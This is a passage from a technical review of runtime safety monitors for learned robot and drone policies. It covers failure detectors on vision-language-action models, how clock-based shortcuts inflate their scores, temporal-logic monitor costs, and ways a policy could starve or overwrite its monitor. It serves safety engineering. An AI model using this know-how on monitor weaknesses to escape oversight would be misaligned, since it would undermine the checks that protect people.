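If the threshold is the highest score from 19 calibration runs, the guaranteed limit on the false alarm rate is 1 in 20, or 5%. A 1% limit requires 99 runs. Agia calibrated the monitor for the chair-pushing robot on only ten runs, using the 95th percentile of their scores. Ten runs are too few to guarantee a 5% limit, because even a threshold at the highest of ten scores guarantees only 1 in 11, or about 9%.

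A normal score early in a task may be alarming later, so SAFE, FAIL-Detect and Foresight let the threshold vary with time. Zhang and colleagues calculate it as

δ(t) = μ(t) + qσ(t)

where μ(t) is the average score of successful runs at time t and σ(t) measures how much they vary. To find q, they take each calibration run's largest deviation from the average, measured in units of σ(t), and pick the value that all but the permitted share of runs stay below. The limit still applies to whole runs. Seligmann and colleagues use a constant threshold instead, because some of their tasks vary too much in length for one schedule to fit every run.

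The false alarm guarantee holds only if new runs come from the same conditions as the calibration runs, so moving the robot to a different kitchen could invalidate it. SAFE's thresholds come from familiar tasks, so strictly speaking the guarantee doesn't cover the new tasks SAFE is meant for. Conformal calibration on successful runs also doesn't show how many failures a detector misses. A detector that produced random numbers could meet the same false alarm limit. Agia notes that a guarantee of catching failures would also require data from failed runs.

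### Progress Probes: a monitor with 2,000 parameters

*Progress Probes P²* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes the smallest detector in this group. The detector estimates how much of the task is left and raises an alarm when the robot falls behind schedule. It monitors π0.5, an open vision-language-action (VLA) model from Physical Intelligence.

The team starts with recordings of successful runs. In a run that lasts T steps, the label at step t is the share of the run still to come:

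ζ = 1 − t/T

This falls from 1 to 0 and needs no human annotation. The team feeds the recordings through the policy, takes the activations z of one layer, and averages them over all the tokens, the pieces into which the policy divides its input. Ordinary linear regression then finds the weights w and the constant b that best predict the label:

ζ̂ = w·z + b

This is a linear probe, and it has about 2,000 trained parameters. During operation, the monitor compares the probe's estimate with the share that should be left at this point if the run were of average length μ_T. Its score is

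s = ζ̂ − (1 − t/μ_T)

A positive score s means the robot is behind schedule. The monitor raises an alarm when s exceeds a threshold δ, and does not flag robots that are ahead.

In a made-up example, successful runs take 20 seconds on average and δ is 0.2. The robot works normally for 10 seconds and then gets stuck with half the task left. The probe keeps estimating 0.5, while the expected share falls to 0.3 by the 14-second mark. The score is then 0.2, so the alarm goes off about 4 seconds after the robot got stuck. In general, if a robot stalls while on schedule, the alarm goes off δμ_T later.

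A lower threshold would shorten the delay, but it would also flag successful runs that are slow. At the end of any successful run, an accurate probe estimates zero, so the score is T/μ_T − 1. With δ at 0.2, the monitor will flag every run that takes more than 20% longer than average, even if nothing has gone wrong. The natural variation in task duration therefore limits how early this monitor can detect a failure, however good the probe is.

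Bhardwaj and colleagues trained the probe on 300 successful simulated runs of six tasks, keeping a fifth of them for validation and calibration. They tested it on 600 new runs, half of them failures. They compared it mainly with Robometer, a four-billion-parameter model that estimates progress from video, which they fine-tuned on successes and failures. The probe took 0.026 milliseconds per check and Robometer took 550, about 20,000 times as long. When the team scored each run by its highest value, the probe's AUROC was 0.909 and Robometer's was 0.922. SAFE, which was also trained on failures, reached 0.930. On tasks left out of training, the probe's AUROC was still 0.900.

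A linear probe with 2,000 parameters nearly matched a model two million times its size. This is less surprising given that the probe's inputs come from a policy with billions of parameters. In a separate comparison, the team fitted the same kind of probe to PaliGemma, the vision-language model that π0.5 was built on, which has had no training on robot actions. That probe scored 0.88, compared with 0.93 for the π0.5 probe. Training on robot actions seems to make task progress easier to read from the model, but most of the information was available without it.

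AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds but does not measure when the alarm comes. The next table gives the share of failures each detector had caught by different points in the run, at a fixed 5% false alarm rate.

| Detector | 25% of the run | 50% | 75% | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress Probe | 0% | 19% | 54% | 64% |
| SAFE, simpler version | 0% | 8% | 41% | 77% |
| SAFE, version with memory | 11% | 37% | 59% | 72% |
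| Robometer, fine-tuned | 0% | 34% | 62% | 72% |

The probe never caught more than a third of the failures, and it had caught only about a fifth by the halfway point. The larger models did somewhat better, but none had caught 40% by then. A 5% false alarm rate is also high for a robot that seldom fails, because most of its alarms would be false.

### The probe on a real robot arm

Bhardwaj and colleagues then tried the probe on a Franka arm with six tasks, using ten successful and ten failed runs of each. This time they marked by hand when each failure happened and scored individual moments instead of whole runs. The table gives the AUROC for each task. The last two columns show results when the detector had not trained on that task.

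| Task | Probe | FAIL-Detect | Robometer, fine-tuned | Probe, new task | FAIL-Detect, new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack two blocks | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| Put a knife in a bowl | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Take one spoon, leave the other | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Move an open bag of candy | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| Move an open bag of coffee | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
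| Pour coffee beans | 0.26 | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Mean of the six figures | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| Mean printed in the paper | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.69 |

For familiar tasks, the printed means do not match the scores they are supposed to summarise. The paper ranks the probe first with a mean of 0.78, but the probe's six scores average 0.72 and FAIL-Detect's average 0.76, which puts FAIL-Detect ahead. The largest discrepancy is for the simpler version of SAFE, whose scores average 0.58 instead of the printed 0.73. The printed means may come from pooling the moments from all tasks before calculating the AUROC, which can give a different number, but the caption describes an average across the six tasks.

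The probe's score of 0.26 on the coffee bean task is also hard to explain. It is far below chance, so the probe tended to rate failed moments as healthier than normal ones. Bhardwaj and colleagues explain that beans can spill by bad luck even when the robot moves correctly, and that a few spilled beans take up so little of the image that the activations may hardly change. That would account for a score near 0.5, but not for why the probe scored 0.84 on the same task when it had never trained on it. A typing error alone would not explain the discrepancy either, because replacing 0.26 with 0.84 would raise the mean to 0.82, not 0.78.

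The results for new tasks are internally consistent, and the probe clearly leads on them. But the claim that it beats every rival on real hardware is poorly supported until someone corrects the other table. Each figure is also quite uncertain because there were only 20 runs per task. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) reports a similarly uncertain result. Its best monitor for a real robot running π0.5 scored 0.84, with a confidence interval from 0.64 to 1.00.

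### Early alarms, accurate alarms and clocks

Detectors also have to trade early alarms against accurate ones. Liu, Qing and colleagues ran ReAP and its rivals on the same simulated runs and found several detectors near one end or the other of this trade-off. One method that measures the policy's uncertainty gave its first alarm after 16% of a failed run on average, but its balanced accuracy was only 0.53. With a different policy, FIPER reached 0.81 but took 81% of the run. In that second test, ReAP reached 0.77 after 33% of the run. (These times count a missed failure as an alarm at the very end.)

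Seligmann and colleagues compare detectors without choosing a threshold for each. They plot average detection time against precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and measure the area under the curve. By this measure, reading activations usually gave earlier alarms than comparing action chunks, but comparing chunks gave more accurate ones. Combining the two methods was more dependable across tasks.

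Early alarms are also hard to interpret. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, a monitor that used the full activations gave earlier alarms than one that used a small set of named features. But 29 to 38% of the full-activation monitor's alarms came before the failure had begun, compared with 7 to 21% for the named-feature monitor. Some of these may have been real forecasts, while others may have been false alarms in runs that later failed for an unrelated reason. Both kinds would improve a monitor's score on the usual metrics.

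A more basic problem is that many tests make failures easy to detect. A successful run normally ends when the robot finishes, while a failed one continues until time runs out. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *EgoOddball*, show the effect of this by testing a detector that only counts steps. In recordings of Agia's chair-pushing robot, one successful run ends at step 16 and one failed run at step 48. The detector, calibrated on successful runs, raises its alarm at step 24, so it classifies both runs correctly without observing the robot.

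The clock matched or beat FIPER's balanced accuracy on four of FIPER's five tasks, scoring 0.97 to FIPER's 0.71 on one of them. Li and colleagues then recorded 816 new runs with another policy and changed only the rule for ending a run. This raised the clock's balanced accuracy from 0.50 to 0.97.

FIPER did better on a measure that gives less credit for late alarms, where the clock never outperformed it by a significant margin. But when Li and colleagues looked only at runs still going after a quarter of the maximum length, so that elapsed time could not help identify failures, FIPER's balanced accuracy was between 0.53 and 0.67. This means much of its apparent skill had come from the length of the runs.

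The formula in Progress Probes includes elapsed time. If the probe always gave the same estimate, s would still rise with time, and the alarm would go off at the same moment in every run. Bhardwaj and colleagues did not compare their monitor with one that uses only elapsed time, so it is unclear how much of the 0.909 comes from the activations. The activations must contribute something, since the same formula scored as low as 0.61 with another model's activations, but that does not show what elapsed time alone would have scored.

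A monitor can legitimately use elapsed time to detect failure. A robot that has taken twice as long as usual is probably in trouble, and a timeout requires almost no computation on a microcontroller. If a detector needs a graphics processor, its developers should show how much it adds to a timeout. In 1,248 simulated runs of two tasks, Li and colleagues found that adding a visual detector to information about the robot's state and actions raised the AUROC by only 0.0035. Two tasks and one visual detector are too few to be conclusive, but a monitor without a camera might lose very little on tasks like these.

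### What the detectors cost

The table below lists the published running times. These exclude the policy's own computation, though FAIL-Detect, SAFE and Progress Probes depend on that computation for their input.

| Detector | Input | Training data | Time per check | Processor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress Probes | Activations | Successes | 0.026 ms | RTX A6000 |
| SAFE | Activations | Successes and failures | 0.12–0.18 ms | RTX A6000 |
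| FAIL-Detect | Activations | Successes | 0.17 ms | RTX A6000 |
| VLA-FAIL | Activations, actions | Successes | 1–3 ms | RTX 5090 |
| ReAP | Images, actions | Successes and failures | 10 ms for present risk, 14 ms for future risk | A800 |
| STAC | Actions | Successes | about 157 ms | A800 |
| FIPER | Images, actions | Successes | about 158 ms | A800 |
| Foresight | Images, actions | Successes and failures | 184 ms | H200 |
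| RoboMonitor | Images | Successes and failures, labelled moment by moment | 180–200 ms | RTX PRO 6000 |
| Robometer, fine-tuned | Images | Successes and failures | 550 ms | RTX A6000 |
| Sentinel's video model | Images | None for the task | about 14 seconds | Cloud |

These figures are only a rough guide, because teams measure different things. Bhardwaj and colleagues list STAC at 0.4 milliseconds, while Liu, Qing and colleagues' measurements imply about 157 milliseconds. The lower figure probably leaves out the time STAC needs to sample extra action chunks. Zhang and colleagues' version of FAIL-Detect took 6.28 milliseconds on a faster card than the one in the table.

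A detector's accuracy also varies between papers. The simpler version of SAFE scored 0.90 on familiar tasks when its designers tested it with the policy π0-FAST on a set of ten simulated tasks. Zhang and colleagues tested their version of it with the same policy and tasks and got 0.52. Rival teams may not tune a detector as carefully as its designers did, so when a new detector outperforms older ones in its own paper, that is weak evidence that it is better.

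Foresight, which needs more compute, had no advantage on those ten tasks, where its AUROC was 0.89 against 0.91 for the better version of SAFE. It did better on household tasks more than 30 times as long, with a balanced accuracy of 0.78 against 0.64 for the best rival. It also doesn't need access to the policy's activations, but it doesn't always transfer well between policies. A version trained on runs of π0.5 scored 0.94 on a simpler policy, but one trained on the simpler policy scored 0.56 on π0.5. Zhang and colleagues suggest that π0.5 often recovers from mistakes, and that a detector trained without examples of recovery may classify those mistakes as failures.

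RoboMonitor is a slow detector, but it can work when the task allows for the delay. Ajith and colleagues connected it to a two-armed robot that packs reels and let it trigger recovery moves. In 40 real trials it detected 15 of 18 failures, and the robot recovered from 13 of them. It never triggered a recovery by mistake. At a fifth of a second, RoboMonitor is fast enough to detect a dropped reel, but a drone at top speed would travel more than 5 metres in that time. RoboMonitor also needed people to label recordings moment by moment. With 52 labelled runs it was worse at recognising failures than a fine-tuned Robometer, and it was better only with 100.

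All the local running times come from workstation or server graphics cards. Nobody seems to have published timings from the computers that robots carry, such as a Jetson, and Zhang and colleagues say that running Foresight on a robot would be challenging. The arithmetic for the smallest detectors would hardly be an obstacle. The probe's 2,000 weights fit into 8 KB at 4 bytes each, and a Pixhawk's microcontroller could multiply them by their inputs and add up the results in well under a millisecond.

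The microcontroller could not produce the input itself, though, because the activations exist only on the processor that runs the policy. That processor would have to average them and send the averages to the microcontroller after every call. A probe on separate hardware would therefore still depend on the policy and its computer, unlike a monitor with its own sensors. If the averages stopped arriving, the probe could only treat that as a failure, as the pendulum's monitor did with late commands.

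## How is a monitor fitted into microseconds and kilobytes, and how is it verified?

Engineers can catch many failures without a learned detector, because they can write down in advance what the robot has to do. A rule such as "after a low-battery warning, land within 60 seconds" depends on two facts about the drone that even a small chip can check. But the rule applies over time, so the monitor has to store information about earlier events. Engineers need to know before take-off how much memory and processor time this will require.

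### From a sentence to a formula

Engineers usually write such rules in temporal logic, which adds operators for time to "and", "or" and "not". Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, define "always" (□) as true now and at every later moment, and "eventually" (◇) as true now or at some later moment. A variant called signal temporal logic gives these operators time limits and turns sensor readings into true-or-false statements by comparing them with thresholds. If w means that the low-battery warning is on and l means that the drone is on the ground, the rule becomes

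□(w → ◇[0,60] l)

In words, whenever the warning is on, the drone is on the ground at some moment within the next 60 seconds.

Once the drone lands, a monitor can confirm that it obeyed this rule, but the monitor cannot report a violation until the 60 seconds are over, when the battery may already be empty. SOTER's battery monitor avoids this problem by predicting how much charge a landing will take. Engineers using temporal logic could add a rule with an earlier deadline, for example that the drone must be descending within 10 seconds of the warning.

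### Counting the memory

R2U2, a monitor from Iowa State University, checks rules in a version of temporal logic where every time limit is finite. Aurandt, Jones and Rozier, in *Towards a Safe, Verified Runtime Monitor for Embedded Systems*, describe how it works. R2U2 produces a verdict for every time step, so the "always" at the front of the rule is unnecessary. It rewrites "if w, then x" as "not w, or x", which gives

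¬w ∨ ◇[0,60] l

It then breaks the formula into parts and evaluates the smallest ones first. Each part writes its time-stamped results to a queue that the next part reads.

The "or" needs both of its inputs for the same moment. R2U2 knows at once whether the warning is on, but it may have to wait 60 seconds to find out whether the drone lands in time. Until then, the result for ¬w has to stay in its queue. The number of slots a queue needs is

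max(longest delay of the other input − shortest delay of this one, 0) + 1

With one check a second, the queue for ¬w needs 60 − 0 + 1 = 61 slots. The other four queues (for w, l, the "eventually" and the "or") need one slot each, for a total of 65 slots, or 260 bytes at an assumed 4 bytes per slot. The formula's three 16-byte instructions bring the rule to about 300 bytes.

R2U2 merges consecutive identical results, so the queue normally holds only a few entries. Engineers still have to reserve all 61 slots in case the warning switches on and off every second. The memory needed also grows with the checking rate. At 500 checks a second, 60 seconds is 30,000 steps, and the queue would take about 120 KB, well over half of a Crazyflie's memory.

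A program written only for this rule could use far less memory. It only has to track the oldest unanswered warning, because a landing that meets that warning's deadline also meets the deadlines of all later ones. The program could start a counter at the first warning, clear it when the drone lands, and raise an alarm if the counter passes 60 seconds. The counter fits into one byte at one check a second and two bytes at 500 checks a second. R2U2 uses more memory because it handles any combination of operators and gives a verdict for every moment.

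### Measured costs

Aurandt and colleagues ran four sets of rules on a bare microcontroller with a 48 MHz clock and 48 KB of memory. The last column below is a rough estimate for a Pixhawk's 480 MHz processor, assuming it would need the same number of clock cycles.

| Set of rules | Rules | Average clock cycles per time step | Time at 48 MHz | Estimate at 480 MHz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sounding rocket's airbrakes | 16 | 117,827 | 2.5 ms | 0.25 ms |
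| Small satellite's power system | 22 | 257,836 | 5.4 ms | 0.54 ms |
| Random rules about the future | 35 | 266,507 | 5.6 ms | 0.56 ms |
| Random rules about the past | 35 | 384,825 | 8.0 ms | 0.80 ms |

None of these sets would fit in the MonoRace drone's 2-millisecond control period at 48 MHz. On the faster chip, they would take between 12% and 40% of the period on average, though the slowest step could take longer.

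R2U2 needs more computation than the pendulum's instability index. It takes roughly 7,000 to 12,000 cycles per rule, whereas the index took less than half a microsecond on a much faster chip. R2U2 is an interpreter that reads its rules from a table while it runs, so operators can load new rules without changing the program, which is valuable on a satellite. The previous version had no "or" operator and built it from an "and" and three "nots". Adding an "or", along with other changes, made the current version 1.5 to 10.5 times faster on a desktop processor and shrank the queues by a factor of 1.5 to 3.

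NASA's Copilot instead generates a separate C program for each set of rules. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a thermostat that turns the heating on when the average of the last five temperature readings is below 18 °C and off when it is above 21 °C. The generated program keeps the five readings in a ring buffer, a fixed-size array where each new value overwrites the oldest. On a 32-bit chip, the readings and the position in the array take 24 bytes.

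Copilot rejects any rule that needs future values or an unlimited history, so the memory is always fixed in advance. An engineer would have to write the landing rule as a counter, which Copilot could store as a single number. Another of the team's monitors, which checks whether a drone is keeping a safe distance from other aircraft, uses only current positions and speeds, so it needs no ring buffers. The generated code contains no loops or recursion, which makes its longest running time much easier to calculate. The team used random tests and memory-measuring tools to show that the monitors flown on drones at NASA's Langley Research Center stayed within their time and memory bounds.

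### Checking less

The simplest way to save processor time is to check less often. The monitor will then miss anything that begins and ends between two checks, such as a warning that lasts half a second. A longer period between checks also forces the monitor to intervene earlier, as with SOTER.

Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, a 2024 paper from NASA Langley, calculate this cost for two drones flying towards each other. The fallback moves one drone sideways with acceleration A until it is a distance D out of the way. If neither drone flies faster than V and the monitor checks at least every τ seconds, the policy may stay in control only while the gap ahead is greater than

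D + 2V(τ + √(2D/A))

If D is 50 metres, V is 15 metres per second and A is 4 metres per second squared, the sidestep takes 5 seconds and the required gap is 200 + 30τ metres. Checking once a second instead of ten times a second adds 27 metres to that gap. The extra distance hardly matters on a long approach, but in a narrow street it could cause many unnecessary interventions.

Another approach, called software monitoring with controllable overhead, sets a limit on the share of processor time that monitoring may use, such as 5%. The monitoring code runs when certain events occur in the software, such as function calls. A feedback controller measures the time this takes, switches off the checks for some events when it exceeds the limit, and switches them back on as soon as there is time to spare.

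This makes the monitor's overhead predictable but leaves gaps in what it checks. If the monitor skips the low-battery event, the 60-second counter never starts, and if it skips the landing, it raises a false alarm. Software often produces the most events when something is going wrong, so the gaps may come when the monitor is needed most. Engineers can also choose in advance which events to check. Hebballi, Poptani and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Reprogrammable Runtime Monitors for Bounded-time MTL*, mention monitors that check only the data travelling between a chip's components, which is at least ten times less data than checking every instruction would involve. The rules must then be about those transfers, and an error inside the processor can go unnoticed until it affects one.

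### Moving the check to other hardware

A monitor on its own hardware takes no computing time from the policy. One option is an FPGA, a chip whose circuits all work in parallel and can be reconfigured after manufacture. Copilot can generate FPGA designs as well as C code, and the *Copilot-Bluespec* documentation describes the output as constant in memory and time.

Kempa, Zhang and colleagues fitted R2U2 into the knee of a humanoid robot built for the International Space Station (*Embedding Online Runtime Verification for Fault Disambiguation on Robonaut2*). Position sensors in the robot's joints sometimes started up with an error of about 120 degrees. The control software treated the error as a dangerous force and froze the robot until someone on the ground worked out the cause. Sending up new hardware was not an option, so the monitor had to fit into the unused part of an FPGA next to the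 knee.

The existing version of R2U2 was too big, so the team had to redesign it. On a robot that NASA lent them, the new version raised the use of the FPGA's logic tables from 51% to 80%, and of its memory blocks from 2 to 27 out of 32. The final rules need only 142 queue slots, or about 300 bytes if each slot holds a 16-bit time stamp and a one-bit verdict. Most of the extra memory lets operators load different rules later.

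The knee was a good place for this monitor because all of the joint's sensor signals pass through that FPGA. A rule about both legs would need data from elsewhere. Kempa and colleagues were working on spreading rules across several FPGAs. A separate microcontroller is likewise limited to its own sensors and whatever the main computer sends it.

According to Hebballi and colleagues, FPGAs are also slower, larger and use more power than a purpose-built circuit, take a long time to reconfigure, and have a limited connection to the processor. The team therefore designed a monitor to be built into the processor chip. Its queue for the landing rule would hold "maybe" for each recent moment. When the drone lands, every "maybe" from the last 60 seconds would become "true". Any "maybe" that gets older than 60 seconds without a landing would become "false".

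The largest design handles 16 basic statements and 16 operators, takes up 0.55 square millimetres and runs at 1.25 GHz. These figures come from design software, not a finished chip. The design could check every instruction a processor carries out, which is far more than a drone's control loop needs. Its time limits can span at most 256 steps, so it could check the landing rule four times a second but not five.

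### Protecting the monitor from the policy

A monitor that shares a processor with the policy may never get to run. de Niza, Andersson and Moreno, in *Safety Enforcement for the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, explain why with a standard result about programs that run periodically. If the program with the shortest period always has priority, every program will finish on time as long as

C₁/T₁ + C₂/T₂ + … ≤ 0.69

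where C and T are worst-case execution times and periods, as before. Suppose the policy needs 0.8 milliseconds in every 2, and the monitor needs 2 milliseconds in every 10. The sum is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, so both should be fine. But the 0.8 is a figure for software that nobody has verified. If the policy gets stuck in a loop or starts taking the full 2 milliseconds, the monitor will get no time at all.

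The operating system can prevent this by giving the policy a fixed time budget in each period and pausing it when the budget runs out. The monitor runs on time, but the motors still don't get a command from the policy. De Niza and colleagues therefore reserve a little extra time for a small verified routine, which sends a safe default command such as "hover" just before the deadline. The policy may finish computing its command later, but that command is based on old sensor readings, so the designers have to decide whether the drone should still use it.

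The test used a small Parrot drone that had to stay inside a geofence. A person with a game controller took the place of the policy, and the control software ran on a laptop. The monitor itself overran its time limit. It checked each command with a general-purpose logic solver, and the team never managed to guarantee a maximum time for it. When the solver took too long, the default command made the drone hover, and the drone stayed inside the fence.

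The monitor's memory needs protection too, because a faulty policy could overwrite the monitor's data. Many microcontrollers have a memory protection unit, a circuit that stops a program from using memory outside its own area. It works only if the operating system sets it up correctly. Rindisbacher, Johnson and colleagues, in *TickTock*, set out to verify that Tock, a microcontroller operating system already in use, does so. They found several subtle bugs that broke the isolation, many of which would have let a malicious program take over the whole system.

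Separate boards avoid most of these problems. Each has its own processor and memory, so the policy can affect the monitor only through the cable between them. The extra board adds weight, uses power and delays messages slightly, and both boards may still depend on the same battery. A hypervisor, like the one on Nesti and colleagues' pendulum and rover, provides similar separation on a single chip, but the policy and monitor usually still compete for access to main memory, and the hypervisor becomes part of the trusted code.

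### Does the code match the rule?

Scott and colleagues built a tool that checks Copilot's output every time it generates a program. The tool translates both the original rules and the C code into logical formulas, then asks a solver to prove two things:

- The C program's starting memory matches the starting values in the rules.
- If the two match at one step, then for any sensor input they also match at the next, and both raise the same alarms.

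Together these prove that the two match at every step, however long the monitor runs. The tool also checks that the C code cannot crash, or that it crashes only where the rules are undefined. An earlier method of checking Copilot's code covered only arithmetic errors, according to *Monitoring Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020).

The tool found several bugs in Copilot, which its developers have since fixed. In some cases, the generated code could access memory it should not have. In another, a function that returns the sign of a number gave 1 instead of 0 when the input was zero. The project took just under a year, a short time for work of this kind.

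The proof still depends on Clang, a widely used compiler that the tool uses to translate the C code. The tool checks a version compiled without optimisations, so users who deploy an optimised version have to trust the compiler to preserve its behaviour. The tool normally checks only that both sides carry out the same decimal calculations in the same order, not what the results are. It also assumes that the code users write to respond to alarms does not interfere with the monitor's memory.

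R2U2 needs a different kind of proof because a single program has to handle every possible rule. Kempa and colleagues proved its operators correct, but the proofs assumed that its queues worked properly. Aurandt and colleagues later found that the queues did not. For example, a queue with a single slot always appeared to be empty. The problem did not show up in earlier versions because they gave every queue two extra slots.

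Aurandt and colleagues proved the corrected algorithms by hand and rewrote R2U2 in Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors. They then checked the code for 25 operators with a verification tool and found places where adding or multiplying large integers could overflow and wrap around to a wrong value. The tool could not handle decimal numbers or some other parts of the code, and the check did not cover the program that translates written rules into R2U2's instructions.

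Proving that a monitor's code follows its rules does not show that the rules are right. On the space station robot, the code correctly implemented the first rules, which compared two position sensors with a third sensor on the motor and flagged whichever one disagreed with it. When a robot on the ground later developed the same fault, the recordings showed the motor sensor jumping to an impossible 998 radians. The team rewrote the rules to look for that jump and check which position sensor had moved at the same time. This increased the number of instructions from 17 to 154, or 100 after the team removed duplicates. The new rules caught the recorded faults without any false alarms.

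### Does the rule keep the machine safe?

Slagel and colleagues deal with this question for Simplex designs. They wrote their proofs in PVS, a program that checks every step of a mathematical argument. Their method treats the policy as a black box and reduces the safety of the whole system to three conditions. Let S be the safety requirement, M the condition the monitor checks, and G a condition that makes it safe for the fallback to take over:

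1. At the start, S holds, and so does either M or G.
2. If S holds and the policy flies with a check at least every τ seconds, S continues to hold. Whenever M fails, G holds.
3. If G holds when the fallback takes over, S holds for as long as the fallback is in control.

PVS has checked the general argument, so engineers only need to prove the three conditions for their own machine. As with SOTER, they still need limits on what the policy can do, such as a maximum speed. The proofs also give limits on the time between checks. For the two drones flying towards each other, τ must be less than √(2D/A), which is 5 seconds with the numbers above.

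Another example shows why engineers should not rely on the published formulas alone. One drone follows another and has to stay more than D behind it. Let ΔV be the largest possible difference in speed and A the follower's braking deceleration. The condition in the paper simplifies to a gap greater than

D + ΔV²/2A − Aτ²/2

The printed formula cannot be right, because it allows a smaller gap when the monitor checks less often. The follower can close the gap by a further ΔVτ before the next check, so the last term should be +ΔVτ. With ΔV = 10 metres per second, A = 5 metres per second squared and τ = 1 second, the printed formula allows a gap of 7.5 metres beyond D, but the follower needs 20, so a monitor that used the formula would be unsafe. The team's published PVS files may contain the correct condition.

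The proofs also cover only a mathematical model of the aircraft. Slagel and colleagues do not address the difficulties of putting such a system into industrial use. A complete argument would still have to show that the monitor's code matches M and always runs on time.

### What aviation standards ask for

Aviation developers also have to convince the people who certify the aircraft. Scott and colleagues' tool can print every goal it proved and where in the program it came from, so auditors can follow the argument. DO-333, an official guidance document, covers the use of such mathematical proofs in certification. Under NASA's own software classes, the team develops the tool as research software, and NASA has already used code generated by Copilot in missions in a more critical class.

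The main standard for runtime assurance is ASTM F3269-21, published in 2021, which covers ways to safely limit the behaviour of aircraft systems that contain complex functions. Under this standard, developers apply the usual strict assurance to the monitor, the switch and the fallback, so that less depends on the complex function. Slagel and colleagues cite it, along with NASA's preliminary recommendations from 2023, as guidance for using machine learning in aircraft.

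Other documents cover the learned component itself, but in 2024 they were still at an early stage. In a concept paper, the European regulator, EASA, had asked developers to define a system's operating conditions, manage its training data and show how well the trained model performs. In a roadmap, the US regulator, the FAA, had distinguished systems that stop learning before they enter service from those that continue to learn. The standards organisations SAE and EUROCAE were drafting a joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324, for developing and certifying systems with learned components. All three were steps towards firmer requirements, so developers should check for later versions before planning a certification.

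## How well have these systems worked in tests and in service?

Proofs about a monitor apply to a mathematical model of the machine, so engineers also need evidence about how the whole system performs. Simulations can run for hundreds of hours at little expense and include situations too dangerous to fly, but their results depend on how accurate the simulator is. Flight tests add real wind, sensors and delays, but they are few, and the pilots usually choose the situations in advance. Routine service covers whatever happens over many more hours, though nobody can rerun an event to see how it would have ended without the monitor.

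A test record with no failures also leaves the true failure rate uncertain. If a system completes n independent trials without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Thirty flights without a failure are therefore compatible with a system that fails on one flight in ten. To show that a drone crashes less than once in 10,000 hours, a team would need about 30,000 hours without a crash.

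### SOTER's 104 simulated hours

Desai and colleagues tested SOTER, the framework that looks two monitor periods ahead, on a simulated drone that repeatedly visited random points in a city. SOTER protected the battery, the path planner and the controller that follows the path. The untrusted parts seem to have been conventional software rather than neural networks. One was the PX4 autopilot's controller, which overshoots at high speed. Another was a standard planner to which the team had deliberately added bugs, so some of its paths ran through obstacles.

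The drone flew about 1,505 kilometres in 104 hours. The fallbacks took over 109 times, and the drone crashed 34 times. The untrusted software was in control more than 96% of the time.

Desai and colleagues recorded 109 takeovers by the fallback and 34 crashes, or about one takeover an hour and one crash every three hours. They describe the takeovers as cases in which the fallback avoided a potential failure, so the 109 probably don't include the crashes. If so, the monitor switched 143 times, and almost one switch in four ended in a crash. In every crash, the fallback started too late. They believe a real-time operating system would prevent these crashes, which is plausible, but they had not tried one.

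It is also unclear how many crashes the monitor prevented. SOTER switches to the fallback controller when some possible sequence of commands could cause a collision, so the drone might have avoided a collision in some of the 109 cases without a takeover. To find out, the team could have restarted the simulator from the moment of each takeover, left the untrusted software in control and counted the collisions, but they do not report doing so.

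SOTER slowed the drone more in another of the team's tests than the 96% figure suggests. On a short course through four points, the drone took 10 seconds on average with the untrusted controller alone, which could hit obstacles. It took 14 seconds with SOTER, or 40% longer, and 24 seconds with the fallback alone. In one plotted run on this course, the fallback took over several times. Each controller's share of the time in control depends heavily on how close the route runs to obstacles.

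Desai and colleagues also flew a real drone, a 3DR Iris, and published videos. The paper doesn't give the number of flights, flying hours or takeovers, so the flights show that the software runs on a drone but not how reliably.

### Auto GCAS on the F-16

The best evidence from routine service comes from a monitor for human pilots. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) entered service on US Air Force F-16s in late 2014. It is meant to stop pilots from flying undamaged aircraft into the ground, which usually happens because they have passed out, become disoriented or fixed their attention on something else. According to Air Force statistics in Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, such crashes account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths.

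The software predicts the aircraft's path from its navigation data and performance, and compares it with a stored terrain map. If a collision is imminent, the software rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity. The pilot can override it. The arrangement is close to a Simplex design, with the pilot as the unverified controller and the roll and pull as the fallback.

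Auto GCAS waits until the last instant to act because fighter pilots often fly low or dive on purpose. According to Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery*, one of the system's design rules is to activate only when necessary to prevent a ground collision. Pulling up earlier would leave more room for error but would also spoil attacks and training runs that were going well.

Hobbs and colleagues describe a rescue over Arizona in May 2016. A student pilot passed out in a turn of nearly 9 g, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor, watching from another aircraft, called "recover" over the radio three times. Auto GCAS took over at about the time of the third call and levelled the aircraft out less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

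Lockheed Martin, which developed the automatic ground collision avoidance system with the Air Force Research Laboratory and NASA, says the system has saved 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. The head of its Israeli division repeated those figures at a conference, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026), published on 2 December. The laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives a count of 11 aircraft and 12 pilots.

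The Aviationist's *Automatic Terrain Awareness and Warning System Certified on USMC F/A-18s* (2025) gives the newest figure, 12 F-16s saved, which is the same as the count for 2022. The figure may be out of date, or the system may not have saved another F-16 since then.

### What counts as a save?

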